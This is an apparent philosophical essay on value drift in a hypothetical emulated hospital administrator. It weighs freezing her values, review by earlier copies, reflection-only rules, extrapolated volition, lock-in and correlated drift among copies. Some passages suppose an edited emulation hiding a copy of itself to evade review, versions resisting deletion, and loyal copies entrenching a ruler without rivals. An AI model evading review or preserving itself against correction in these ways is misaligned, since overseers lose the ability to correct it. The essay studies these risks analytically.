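His solution was to have the original self, from before the first edit, judge every later version, so that no series of approvals could move the standard. But he saw that the original might not understand what a much later self had gained, and so could put an absolute limit on how far that self could develop. This resembles the distance limit, except that the limit is what the original Judith can understand.

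Badger (1998) pointed out that an edited self could also evade the Judge by hiding a copy of herself, and would do so if she liked what she had become and expected the Judge to reject her. Bailey replied that the edited self should have only provisional rights and no power to set up a gatekeeper of her own. An edit is therefore reversible only if the operator closely controls the edited Judith throughout the trial, which she may reasonably resent.

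### How long a mistake lasts

Some corruptions will get past the trial, so the hospital should go on reviewing Judith afterwards. Let d be the chance that one review catches a given corruption, and L the average number of review periods the corruption lasts. One period passes before the first review. If that review misses the corruption, which happens with probability 1 − d, the wait starts again. So

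L = 1 + (1 − d)L, which gives L = 1/d.

With yearly reviews and d = 0.25, a corruption lasts four years on average.

This assumes the reviewer stays equally good at noticing it. Under Bailey's first scheme, each approved self becomes the next Judge, so a corruption that passes one review is also in the mind that carries out the next. Finney worried about something like a cult that draws a person in gradually, until the Judge is helping to enforce the new outlook. Love can change people just as gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that decades together are transformative, even though no single coffee or dinner is.

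Suppose d starts at 0.5 and halves after each review that misses the corruption. The chance that it survives every review is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29

If d had stayed at 0.5, a corruption would have lasted two periods on average. Now nearly three in ten corruptions last for the rest of Judith's existence.

If the original Judith does the reviewing, d won't fall for this reason, but she may raise more false alarms. If each review has a chance f of wrongly reversing a good change, then by the same reasoning the change lasts 1/f periods on average. With yearly reviews and f = 0.02, the average is 50 years. If Judith has learned so much that the original can no longer follow her, and f rises to 0.2, the average drops to five years. The hospital could ask both the original and the most recently approved Judith to review each change, and bring in outsiders when they disagree.

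### What going back leaves in place

Suppose the edited Judith does her real job during the trial month, and the hospital then decides the edit was a mistake and restores Monday's file. The patients she turned away have still gone without treatment, and some may have died. She may have promised a clinic five years of funding, and although the restored Judith doesn't remember this, the clinic has already hired its nurses. If the edited Judith took a bribe, the restored Judith never decided to take it. Punishing her would seem unfair, but if nobody were punished, any emulation could get away with a crime by editing itself, committing the crime and then restoring its earlier copy.

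Hanson (1998), replying to Finney, objected that Bailey's scheme assumes an unrealistic degree of individuality. It takes more than a day to find out whether you like a new version of yourself, but if you wait a week or a month, your friends, colleagues and clients will have dealt with that version and won't want to repeat those dealings with the old one. Two friends might also change together in ways they both like, and then find that one's old self approves the change while the other's rejects it. Such a split becomes likely in a larger group. If ten colleagues edit themselves together and each has an independent 10% chance of going back, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Hanson concludes that review by an old version has a place but is too burdensome to use often.

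The hospital can avoid most of these problems with a sealed trial, in which the edited Judith meets only simulated patients and nobody outside relies on her. But it would learn less about how she behaves with real patients, and it would lose a month of her work.

Copies and knowledge are harder to contain. If the hospital has sent the edited Judith to 100 other hospitals, each has to restore its own copy. If each has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one edited Judith is still running is 63%, by the same calculation as for the 100 edits. And if she has told her colleagues how to dull their own distress, restoring her won't make them forget it. Good changes can also have effects that outlast a restoration. A Judith who came to care about pigs and published her reasons may have persuaded people who will keep making her case after she is restored.

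The edited Judith also has her own claim to continue, since she has lived for a month, perhaps made friends, and wants to go on. As with resets, it is unsettled whether deleting her would be a death, and deletion may be worse the longer she has lived. A longer trial therefore makes the comparison more reliable but also harder to act on.

The hospital could let both Judiths run, but they would have to share one job and one sister. Bailey, quoted by Badger, objected that a rejected version left running might start reviews of her own, and that the versions would eventually need more storage than the universe has. If every version split in two each year, there would be about a billion after thirty years. The hospital could instead pause the edited Judith and keep her file. She would have no life while paused, but the hospital could start her again if it later decided it had chosen the wrong Judith.

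## Can an emulation admit only the changes it reaches by reflection?

The hospital compares an edited Judith with her saved copy to see what has changed, but it could look at what caused the change instead. Under a *reflection-only* rule, the hospital lets Judith come to care about pigs because of a colleague's good argument, but undoes any change caused by flattery, exhaustion, an edit or ten years among her own copies. If people mostly improve by thinking and mostly get worse in other ways, this rule would separate moral learning from corruption, which limits on how fast or how far her values change can't do.

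*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, similarly suggests that it might be good for an institution to resist change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that building such an institution might take some of the same procedures as locking in particular values, and that the builders would have to leave out anything that prevented progress.

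The hospital can't apply such a rule directly to Judith's values, because they are spread through her whole way of thinking. It has to let her values change, notice when they do, work out what caused the change, and then decide whether she may act on it at work. In effect, this freezes her authority to act on changed values unless she reached them by reflection, so the hospital has to be good at recognising when she did.

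### What Judith would want if she knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed reflection as the source of goals for a very powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was.

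On harder questions, learning one missing fact would not be enough for Fred. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further in each other's company. It would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agreed. He meant the procedure only as a starting point that could replace itself with something better, and he was still revising it when he published it.

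He offers three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation, and they apply to one person as well as to humanity. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Judith would agree at once to change suppliers if she learned that the hospital's meat was contaminated, so the distance is short. Caring about pigs is a medium distance, because it might take months of argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, she couldn't understand the result well enough even to find it outrageous. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. For example, perhaps half of her possible futures care about pigs and half don't. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would complain whichever way the hospital decided.

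Yudkowsky warns people not to go very far in guessing what others would conclude on reflection. If someone has heard an argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because we are bad at predicting what others would conclude and too fond of running their lives for their own good. A hospital that cut the hardship fund because Judith "would have agreed on reflection" would deserve the same suspicion. But instead of guessing, the hospital can start a copy of Judith and let her think.

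### A century to think

An AI researcher, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made a person's actual thinking part of the definition of a goal. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a goal by describing a process that would find it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal. One writes down a mathematical model of a single human brain and an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is then whatever utility function the brain comes up with. Similarly, "the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰)" picks out an exact number although nobody can count them. *Indirect decision theory* puts the general idea in one line, where w is a possible world:

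U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

Christiano claimed this was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter asked him to suppose that the commenter had kidnapped him, put him in a box and told him to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the commenter suggested, Christiano might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the thinker in his proposal would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work and a community of copies of herself or emulations of other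 people to work with. He accepted that her values might still change in other ways. For example, she would soon realise that her situation was hypothetical, and she might then change her mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

Other commenters saw dangers in the comfort itself. Someone who controls her whole world might keep creating attractive companions and never start on the question. Her first choices about her surroundings would shape her later ones, so small differences at the start could lead to very different answers. Designing a world might change her character as much as an untested drug would. One commenter thought it was far too much for one person to organise a society of uploads and keep both its members and herself from drifting. Another asked how clever the thinker has to be, since a village fool would presumably fail.

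In Christiano's version, the AI only has to reason about how the centuries of thought would probably come out, without running them. A hospital with a working emulation could run them, so these objections apply to it in full. Suppose it gives Judith a private server and a century to think about animals. She comes back certain of her answer, but she has also had a hundred years of perfect weather and agreeable company. She probably now expects agreement, though no argument persuaded her to.

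The hospital could reduce this problem by having a hundred copies each reflect for a month in different surroundings, some comfortable and some not, with different books and companions. If the answer varies with how comfortable the copies are, something other than argument is influencing it. But a month may be too short for a hard question, and if some copies need ten years, their surroundings will have more time to influence them.

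### Three signs that she has drifted

Whatever the setting, somebody has to judge the resulting version of Judith. *AGI and Lock-in* lists three reasons to suspect that a mind's values have drifted after it learned something new, and each suggests a check.

1. The original stated her values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the later version contradicts them.
2. The original, on hearing a short but faithful summary of what the later version wants, would be confident that it has broken a rule she never wanted broken.
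3. The later version's conclusions depend on the order in which the arguments arrived, or on something else about the process that she herself thinks should make no difference.

The first check needs only a comparison with the record. Suppose Judith wrote on the morning of the scan, "The hospital's money is for its patients." A later Judith who wants to spend some of it on better conditions for pigs contradicts that sentence, so the check counts the change as drift. Suppose she wrote instead, "Nobody's pain should count for less because they are powerless." Then the same change looks like an application of her values, and the frozen Judith falls short of them. She would probably have signed both sentences, so the result depends on which one she wrote down. And a person won't word her principles to allow for a blind spot she doesn't know she has.

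For the second check, the hospital wakes the original Judith and describes her successor to her. Judith at 45 would probably say that her rule was to put patients first, although a reader could fairly interpret the test more narrowly and argue that she never had a rule about pigs for her successor to break. The wording of the description also matters, because the hospital could accurately say either "She takes £50,000 a year from the wards and spends it on pigs" or "She noticed that she had no reason for ignoring an animal's pain, and she now gives it a little weight."

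The suggested check makes rejection more likely still. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that limited AI systems could search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed version reject the more-informed one. Suppose each summary has an independent 10% chance of making the original reject the change. If the searchers try 20 summaries, the chance that at least one leads to rejection is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though the original would accept the change 90% of the time after reading a single summary. Few moral reforms in history could have passed this check, because the searchers could usually have found a true statement about the reform that would shock the previous generation into rejecting it.

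The hospital could let the original spend months reading and arguing about the whole case instead of giving her a summary. She might well come to agree about the pigs. But she would no longer be the less-informed version, and whatever misled her successor could have misled her too. She either knows too little to understand the change or has gone through it herself. Some intermediate amount of explanation may let her understand the reasons and still judge them independently, but nobody knows how to find that amount for a given person and question.

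The third check treats dependence on order as a fault, and it often is one. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that professional philosophers judged a set of moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them, even though the order has no bearing on the right answer. The effect was about as large for the philosophers as for other people.

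But the order in which people learn things can also affect what they conclude. Suppose half of a hundred fresh copies first discuss why a baby's pain matters even though a baby can't reason, and then read about pigs. Most of them are persuaded. The other half first read what better meat would cost the wards, which makes them defensive, and most of them are not persuaded. The check reports this disagreement as possible drift, and a cautious institution would keep the topic away from Judith. An equally good explanation is that one order lets her think and the other doesn't. To choose between the explanations, somebody has to know which order is better for thinking about pigs.

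The third check can also miss corruption. If a year of refusing treatment makes every copy of Judith harsher, whatever the order of the refusals, the copies will all agree and pass the check.

All three signs therefore flag her conversion as drift under ordinary conditions, and two of them can fail to flag her hardening, depending on the record or the circumstances. However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer the signs as grounds for suspicion, for institutions that want to keep drift low, and the hospital could use them in the same way. It would give a flagged change a longer hearing before adopting or reversing it. That avoids automatic reversal, but the people who hold the hearing still need another way to tell a good change from a bad one.

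### When the argument isn't the cause

Under a reflection-only rule, whether a change is admitted depends on its cause, and people are often wrong about what caused their opinions. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him, but inspecting Fred's mind shows that his motive is hatred and the rest is rationalisation. Fred sincerely believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

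Judith would probably have arguments for her hardening as well. After a winter of being lied to, she would say that dishonest patients take beds from honest ones, which is sometimes true. A rule that admitted any change supported by a reason would admit this one.

Yudkowsky imagined a test that can't be run on a living person but can be run on an emulation. The hospital starts a copy saved in the autumn, before the bad winter, and gives her the argument in writing. If she finds it as convincing as her successor does, the argument may be what changed her successor's values, but if she doesn't, the winter changed them. The hospital can repeat this with copies from different days so that the result doesn't depend on her mood on one morning. This *replay test* seems to be the best tool available for a reflection-only rule.

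The rule has a serious drawback, however. Suppose Judith visits a farm and watches a sow bite the bars of her crate for an hour. She comes home changed and writes down what she saw. Last week's copy of Judith reads the account and is unmoved, because she already knew almost all of it. By the replay test, Judith's change came from the visit rather than from an argument, so the rule reverts her to her earlier values. That restores a blind spot that didn't come from a missing fact and may not have come from a mistake in reasoning either.

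The replay test also can't detect a bad argument that works on everyone. Some arguments persuade because they are sound, and others because somebody built them to exploit a weakness in the listener. Suppose a sound argument persuades 60% of fresh copies and a manipulative one only 20%. If Judith meets equal numbers of each, then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, of the arguments that persuade her are sound. Now suppose that lobbyists, suppliers and relatives learn that argument is the only way to change her, and she meets nine manipulative arguments for every sound one. The share falls to

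0.6/(0.6 + 9 × 0.2) = 25%

Judith's judgment is as good as before, but three-quarters of what she accepts is now manipulation. The rule itself has made arguing with her the most effective way to influence the hospital.

The hospital could require that an argument still persuade her after a well-paid opponent has done his best to rebut it. If this lowers the success rate of sound arguments to 50% and that of manipulative ones to 5%, the share of successful arguments that are sound recovers to about 53%. Limiting who may argue with her would help more, but it would give whoever chooses the speakers a good deal of control over her values. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a further precaution: supervisors who could read parts of a mind might watch for large changes in its goals without hearing the argument that caused them, so that the argument couldn't corrupt them too. They would then know that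 Judith's goals had changed, but not whether the change was justified.

### Every step approved, the end rejected

Gandhi slid because somebody paid him for each pill. A mind that changes only by argument could drift just as far without being paid. Suppose Judith concludes that a pig's pain counts. Some years later, she sees no reason to stop at pigs and includes fish, then insects. Since there are vastly more insects than people, she decides that even a tiny chance that they suffer outweighs most of the good a hospital does, and she closes two wards to pay for research on beetle welfare. She considered the arguments carefully at each step, and the Judith before each step approved of it, but Judith at 45 would be appalled by the result.

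Approval at every step places almost no limit on the total change. Suppose each new Judith agrees with the one before on 199 of the 200 hardship appeals, and that the appeal on which they differ is picked at random each time. After k steps, the expected share of appeals on which she agrees with the original is

½(1 + 0.99ᵏ)

This is about 68% after 100 steps and just over 50% after 500. The second figure is about what the hospital would get by tossing a coin for each appeal, even though each Judith differed from the one before her on at most one appeal.

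One reply is that the original's horror at a change doesn't prove that the change is bad. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified that federal law forced every state to treat black people as people. Many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Yudkowsky thinks that something about even a very good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will get better. If he is right, a rule that reverses whatever appals Judith at 45 would reverse some improvements too.

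But Judith may still be horrified after somebody has explained everything to her. She might follow each argument about the beetles, see why her successors accepted it, and still think that they went wrong somewhere around the fish. People sometimes react like this to a proof with an absurd conclusion. They can't find the faulty step, but they are surer that the conclusion is false than that every step is sound, and that can be reasonable. A reflection-only rule that admits one step at a time leaves no room for this kind of objection, because it never requires anyone to judge the overall change.

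The hospital could test whether the route mattered by starting a hundred copies from the same state and having them meet the arguments by different routes. A question settled by a good argument, unlike one settled by random steps, should tend to stay settled. So if nearly all the copies end up with the same view of beetles, chance probably didn't bring them there. If they scatter, the hospital has found what Yudkowsky calls spread, and it shouldn't act on any of their conclusions yet. In his design, an AI that finds too much spread or muddle leaves the question open, asks a programmer, or shuts down safely. As with the judges' votes, agreement among the copies is weaker evidence, since they could all share a flaw.

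At one stage Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easy for our very distant future selves to say "stop" and hard for them to say "do this". If they attached a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we couldn't understand, he didn't think that would be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they had. Under such a rule, the later Judith could prevent the hospital from signing a contract with a crueller farm, but she couldn't close two wards for the beetles. Yudkowsky soon came to see this as a rule for a good place to live and doubted that it belonged in the starting procedure, where it might make later improvement too hard.

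A rule that lets an emulation stop things but not start them has a further problem when the emulation is a hospital administrator, because refusing treatment is also a way to stop something. A hardened Judith could still block many operations. The rule works only after somebody has decided what counts as leaving things as they are. Here, the hospital would have to define paying for treatment as the default and refusing it as an action.

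Yudkowsky also considers appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the final outcome once and answers only yes or no. This would restore the missing check on the changes as a whole, but the answer would depend on who was asked, since the magistrate of 1800 would have rejected us.

### Which reflective Judith should count?

Suppose the hospital solves all of this, and a hundred copies think long and honestly without being manipulated, but they still disagree. Sixty conclude that pigs matter almost as much as people. The other forty conclude that all pain matters but that a hospital has special duties to its patients. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says one of the main problems with Yudkowsky's proposal is that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable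 end points, each best by its own standard, but this didn't worry him much as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

There are also reasons to hope for agreement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think all institutions with philosophical ambitions might eventually behave in very similar ways, from a wide range of starting points, for instance if some form of moral realism is true. Nobody has tested this, and living philosophers are split almost evenly on eating meat, even though they have thought about it a good deal.

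The hospital may not need complete agreement. All hundred copies think that crates are wrong, and they disagree only about how much of the budget to spend avoiding them. The hospital could act on what they share by buying meat from farms without crates if it can afford to, and leave the rest until later. This works when the copies disagree about how much to do, but fails when some think that the others are doing something terrible.

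Philosophers have raised a deeper worry about theories that equate a person's good with what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare several lives properly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. But living one life changes how the next one feels, and someone who has lived a hundred lives can't know what it is like to live one without having known the others. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who had absorbed all that information might be so unlike the original that the original would have no particular reason to take her advice.

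Emulation helps with part of Sobel's problem. A hundred copies can each live a different life from the same starting point, so no life affects how another is experienced. But a Judith who has lived none of those lives must then compare the hundred reports. Emulation does not help with Rosati's problem. If a Judith who has studied philosophy for nine centuries tells Judith at 45 to stop eating bacon, the younger Judith may reasonably ask why this stranger's opinion should bind her more than her sister's does.

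*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) raises similar doubts about the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value, a view Carlsmith had himself been inclined to accept. It groups the problems under circularity, indeterminacy and passivity, and all three arise in Judith's case. To find out what she would value after ideal reflection, the hospital has to choose a kind of reflection. If it asks which kind she would choose after ideal reflection, its reasoning is circular. If it simply picks one, a different choice might have produced a different Judith. And if she waits for the result before deciding what to care about, she treats her own values as a fact about somebody else that she has yet to learn. Carlsmith concludes that nobody can forever aim to approximate the self she would become in ideal conditions, and that at some point, often here and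 now, she has to make herself into someone.

A defender of the reflection-only rule can accept most of this. The hospital only needs a procedure that makes fewer serious mistakes than freezing Judith's values or leaving them open to any change, even if that procedure has no unique authority over her. Freezing has no special authority either, since somebody had to choose the day of the scan. The circularity also seems less of a problem in practice, because people do revise how they think by thinking about it, for example when they learn not to answer angry letters at night.

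One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments offers a way to choose a procedure without first agreeing on values. He imagines terrorists who are careful enough to fear that they might be wrong, and asks what general advice he would give them on building a powerful AI. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, because they would never do it. The advice has to be strong enough to lead people out of very deep mistakes that they can't see, and he should follow it himself. We can ask the same question about the magistrate of 1800, who probably already owned the abolitionists' pamphlets. If we could give him one rule for changing his mind, most of us would tell him to go to Jamaica and talk to the people who cut the cane rather than trust only what he worked out in his library.

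### What changes people's minds?

If arguments rarely change anyone's values, a rule that admits only changes reached by argument nearly freezes an emulation's values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson quotes MacAskill's claim that the most important ways to improve our moral views are reason, reflection and empathy, along with persuasion based on them. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he also doubts that it will in future. He grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

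The two claims are compatible because MacAskill's is about what improves values and Hanson's is about what changes them. Deliberation could be a minor cause of change and still a major cause of improvement. MacAskill's list also includes empathy, which a strict reflection-only rule would block whenever it came from meeting someone instead of thinking about them.

Hanson's view has a good deal of historical support. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and that people's values probably then shifted from equality towards accepting rank. This shift didn't require anyone to win an argument. The spread of Protestantism is a mixed case, because the printing press played a significant part in it by spreading arguments, but had no bearing on whether those arguments were good.

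Slavery is a mixed case too. In 379 Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, preached the earliest known outright condemnation of slavery. He reasoned that people are made in God's image, so nobody may own them. His society took slavery for granted, and he seems to have reached this view largely by thinking about a text that his neighbours also read. So reflection can reach a moral truth very early. But slavery lasted more than 1,400 years after his sermon, so a sound argument that anyone could follow was not enough to end it.

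Experimental results are also mixed. In 2020 Schwitzgebel and the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the rest read and discussed one on giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. This is encouraging for Judith, since the students changed on exactly her question after about an hour's discussion. However, they could also watch a video, and their classmates may have influenced them, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to the argument alone.

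Evidence that circumstances can change people's values comes from the 1969 draft lottery, in which the United States drew birth dates at random to decide which young men to call up first for the war in Vietnam. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker reported in 2011 that men whose numbers put them at risk of being drafted turned more strongly against the war and became more liberal than men with safe numbers. Traces of the difference remained in the 1990s. The men at risk had no access to better arguments, though the danger may have made them think harder about arguments that everyone had heard. Under the replay test, a copy of one of these men from before the lottery would probably not have come to share his new views, and the rule would have returned him to his old ones whether or not he was right about the war.

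How much this matters depends on what else the rule blocks besides learning. In the earlier model, where lower positions are better, Judith's average position settles at b/g, where b is the pull towards corruption and g is the strength of learning, while a frozen Judith stays at 1. Suppose only a quarter of her moral learning comes from argument.

| Policy | Learning (g) | Pull (b) | Long-run position |
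|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all change | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Reflection only, blocks 90% of the pull | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.3 |
| Reflection only, blocks half of the pull | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 1.5 |

The rule improves on openness only if it blocks a larger share of the corruption than of the learning. In the second row it does very well, even though it blocks three-quarters of what she could have learned. In the third, where rationalisation and manipulation get through, she ends up worse than if the hospital had frozen her values. Even in the good case she improves slowly. With no pull, her error would take about 138 steps to halve, compared with 34 if she were open to everything. The numbers are invented, and no study measures what share of people's good changes, or of their bad ones, comes from argument.

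The natural fix is to widen the list of endorsed sources. Moral reflection and democratic votes were only examples, and the hospital could add experiences that a person would sensibly recommend to anyone with power over others, such as living on a poor patient's income for a month. It would admit whatever Judith learned from such an experience, even if a copy of her who had only read about it wasn't moved. The hospital would still ban edits, flattery and bribes, since hardly anyone recommends those as ways to find out what matters.

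Somebody still has to write the list. Judith at 45 would include the month on a poor patient's income, because she already cares about poor patients, but she wouldn't think of the farm. With a general rule, such as "spend time with anyone your decisions affect", she wouldn't have to think of each case in advance, but she would have to decide whether "anyone" includes the pigs.

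## How does the answer change with the emulation's influence?

An emulation's *influence* is how much of the world depends on its choices, counting all its copies. So far, Judith has mostly managed the budget of one hospital. With more influence, she would do more harm if her values became corrupted, but also if they were frozen with a mistake in them, so greater influence seems to strengthen the case both for and against freezing.

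### Four versions of Judith

Suppose Judith retires after the scan and lives privately. If her values are frozen, she never gives money to help animals, and she votes against a law on pig crates. If they are allowed to change and become corrupted, she cheats her neighbours. Her sister can argue with her, her friends can leave her and a court can fine her, and if all of that fails, she still has only one vote among millions.

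Suppose a company copies her a million times and rents the copies to hospitals. Each copy decides 50 hardship appeals a week, and a quirk they all share makes them wrongly refuse one appeal in 1,000, or 50,000 a week in total. Every copy has a manager who can overrule her, but each manager sees only about one of these mistakes every 20 weeks, so nobody is likely to notice the pattern. A patient who is wrongly refused also gains nothing by trying another hospital that uses a copy. If three administrators each had an independent 10% chance of refusing a deserving patient, all three would refuse only one such patient in 1,000. If they were copies with the same blind spot, all three would refuse one in ten.

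As an adviser to a government, Judith decides nothing, and the minister can ignore her. But because she is indifferent to pigs, she now leaves them out of the briefing, so the minister may not know there was a choice to make. If her values become corrupted, she may start giving whatever advice keeps her in favour. Rival advisers, journalists and voters can correct both faults, though slowly, and less well if they consult copies of her too.

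Finally, suppose Judith rules the world without rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* calls a power like this a *dominant institution*. It faces no serious military or economic competition, can produce as many loyal agents as it needs, and tries to stay in control. Past rulers depended on soldiers and clerks who could refuse to obey, but if loyal copies do all the essential work, a strike or a mutiny is no threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could watch every possible opponent, but would probably need to control only powerful weapons, unauthorised travel into space, and perhaps the spread of some ideas.

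Under a world ruler, people would also have no other country to compare their own with. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. The three point out that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let people change its policies by voting. But people would keep that power only as long as the ruler allowed it.

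The next table uses invented numbers. A frozen error does one unit of harm a year to each individual it affects, and corruption does three.

| Case | Individuals affected | Years until outsiders correct it | Harm from frozen error | Harm from corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual | 10 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| Worker with a million copies | 100 million | 5 | 500 million | 1.5 billion |
| Government adviser | 60 million | 10 | 600 million | 1.8 billion |
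| Ruler without rivals | 10 billion | 1,000 | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |

The harm is a trillion times greater in the last row than in the first, but in every row corruption is three times as harmful as the frozen error. Suppose that leaving Judith's values open to change either corrects her error or corrupts her. Freezing then does less harm on average only if the chance of corruption is above one in three. That threshold is the same for the retired Judith and for the ruler, so influence alone doesn't favour freezing.

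But influence may change the chance of corruption or the size of the original error. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to justify one's views to people who disagree. A dictator doesn't face that pressure and need never hear an opposing view. A ruler whose values can change may therefore learn less than an administrator would, and flattery may make her values worse.

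But MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Freezing Stalin's values would have protected them from corruption, but few people would want them protected. If powerful positions tend to attract people like him, powerful emulations are likely to have worse values than an average person, so freezing their values would be worse too.

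Freezing also loses an advantage if Judith becomes a ruler without rivals, because outsiders no longer have the authority to unfreeze her when somebody finds her mistake. Her frozen error may then be as permanent as any corruption.

### Does holding power change people?

If power tends to corrupt people, an emulation's chance of corruption should rise with its influence. Psychologists have tested this mostly with small and temporary kinds of power. In 2006, a team asked some people to remember having power over somebody and others to remember somebody having power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their forehead. Those who remembered having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, which suggested they paid less attention to how others saw things. In further experiments, powerful people were worse at allowing for what others didn't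 know and at reading their emotions.

The forehead result has not replicated well. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a failed one by the Many Labs 3 project in 2016. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports an in-person replication and online versions with American and British participants. Only the online American group showed a difference in the predicted direction. The combined odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a modest effect in either direction.

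Lammers et al. offer one explanation for such failures. Remembering a time when you had power affects you more if the memory comes easily, and groups of participants differ in how easily it comes. That could be right, but it also means the method is a weak way to make anyone feel powerful.

Findings on selfishness and dishonesty are mixed too. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review, argues that power corrupts. It cites brain-imaging experiments in which power made people more bothered by getting less than others and less bothered by getting more. It adds that powerful people often don't notice when they break basic rules of fairness. But *When those who know do share* found no good evidence, across several experiments, that power leads people to keep useful information to themselves. Only the first experiment gave any support for this, and its sample was small.

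Some of the apparent effect may come from who gets power. *Cheating at the Top* concludes that a dominant temperament explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. *Out of Control!?* discusses research suggesting that power amplifies the dispositions people already have. In one study it describes, people who felt powerful behaved more antisocially when thinking of themselves as individuals than as members of a group.

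Studies in which people spend a few minutes remembering a time they had power can't tell us much about holding it for a century. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* covers a longer period, but it studies ordinary promotions. It uses a survey that has questioned about 20,000 Australians every year since 2001, and it links openness to moves into managerial and professional jobs, both as a cause and as a result. But a new manager still has a boss, colleagues and a home to go to. So the evidence doesn't establish whether power would corrupt Judith.

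Emulation would allow a much better experiment. An operator could start 200 copies of Judith from the same state, put half in charge of simulated hospitals, make the other half their subordinates, and compare how the two groups decide the same appeals a year later. The groups couldn't have differed in temperament at the start. However, the copies in charge would still answer to the experimenter, so the result would apply better to the administrator than to the ruler.

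If power mostly amplifies the values a person already has, freezing a good person's values would be safer than freezing an average person's. But freezing might not stop her behaviour from getting worse. Perhaps Judith at 45 treats patients fairly partly because she wants to be fair and partly because she dreads a complaint to the board. Without a board, she would lose the second motive and might treat people worse, even though what she cares about hasn't changed. Power might also make her forget that other people don't know what she knows, which would change her attention rather than her values.

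### A thousand copies, or a thousand people

The company with a million copies of Judith might hope that their individual changes will cancel out. Whether they do depends on how similarly the copies drift.

Take n minds with an equal say in a policy that reflects the average of their values. Let v be the variance of each mind's drift, and r the correlation between the drifts of any two minds. If r is 0, the minds drift independently, and if r is 1, they all drift together. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv, and divide by n²:

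[nv + n(n − 1)rv]/n² = v(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose a policy follows the average of many minds' values, where each mind's drift has variance v and any two minds' drifts have correlation r. If 1,000 minds drift independently, the variance of the average drift is 0.001v, so the average typically drifts about 3% as far as a single mind would. If r is 0.9, as it might be for copies of one mind, the variance is about 0.9v and the average drifts about 95% as far. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below rv. A thousand such copies protect the policy from drift about as well as 1.1 independent minds would.

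Nobody has measured r for emulations, so 0.9 is a guess. It would be lower if the copies worked in different countries and rarely talked, and higher if they all read the same news and each other's notes. Frequent resets keep v small, but averaging can't remove errors already in the saved state.

Correlation also makes drift harder to notice. The difference between two minds' drifts has variance 2v(1 − r), which is 2v if they are independent and 0.2v if r is 0.9. The typical gap between two copies is then less than a third of the gap between two independent minds. An auditor who looks for disagreement will find that the Judiths agree closely, even if they have all moved far from their original values.

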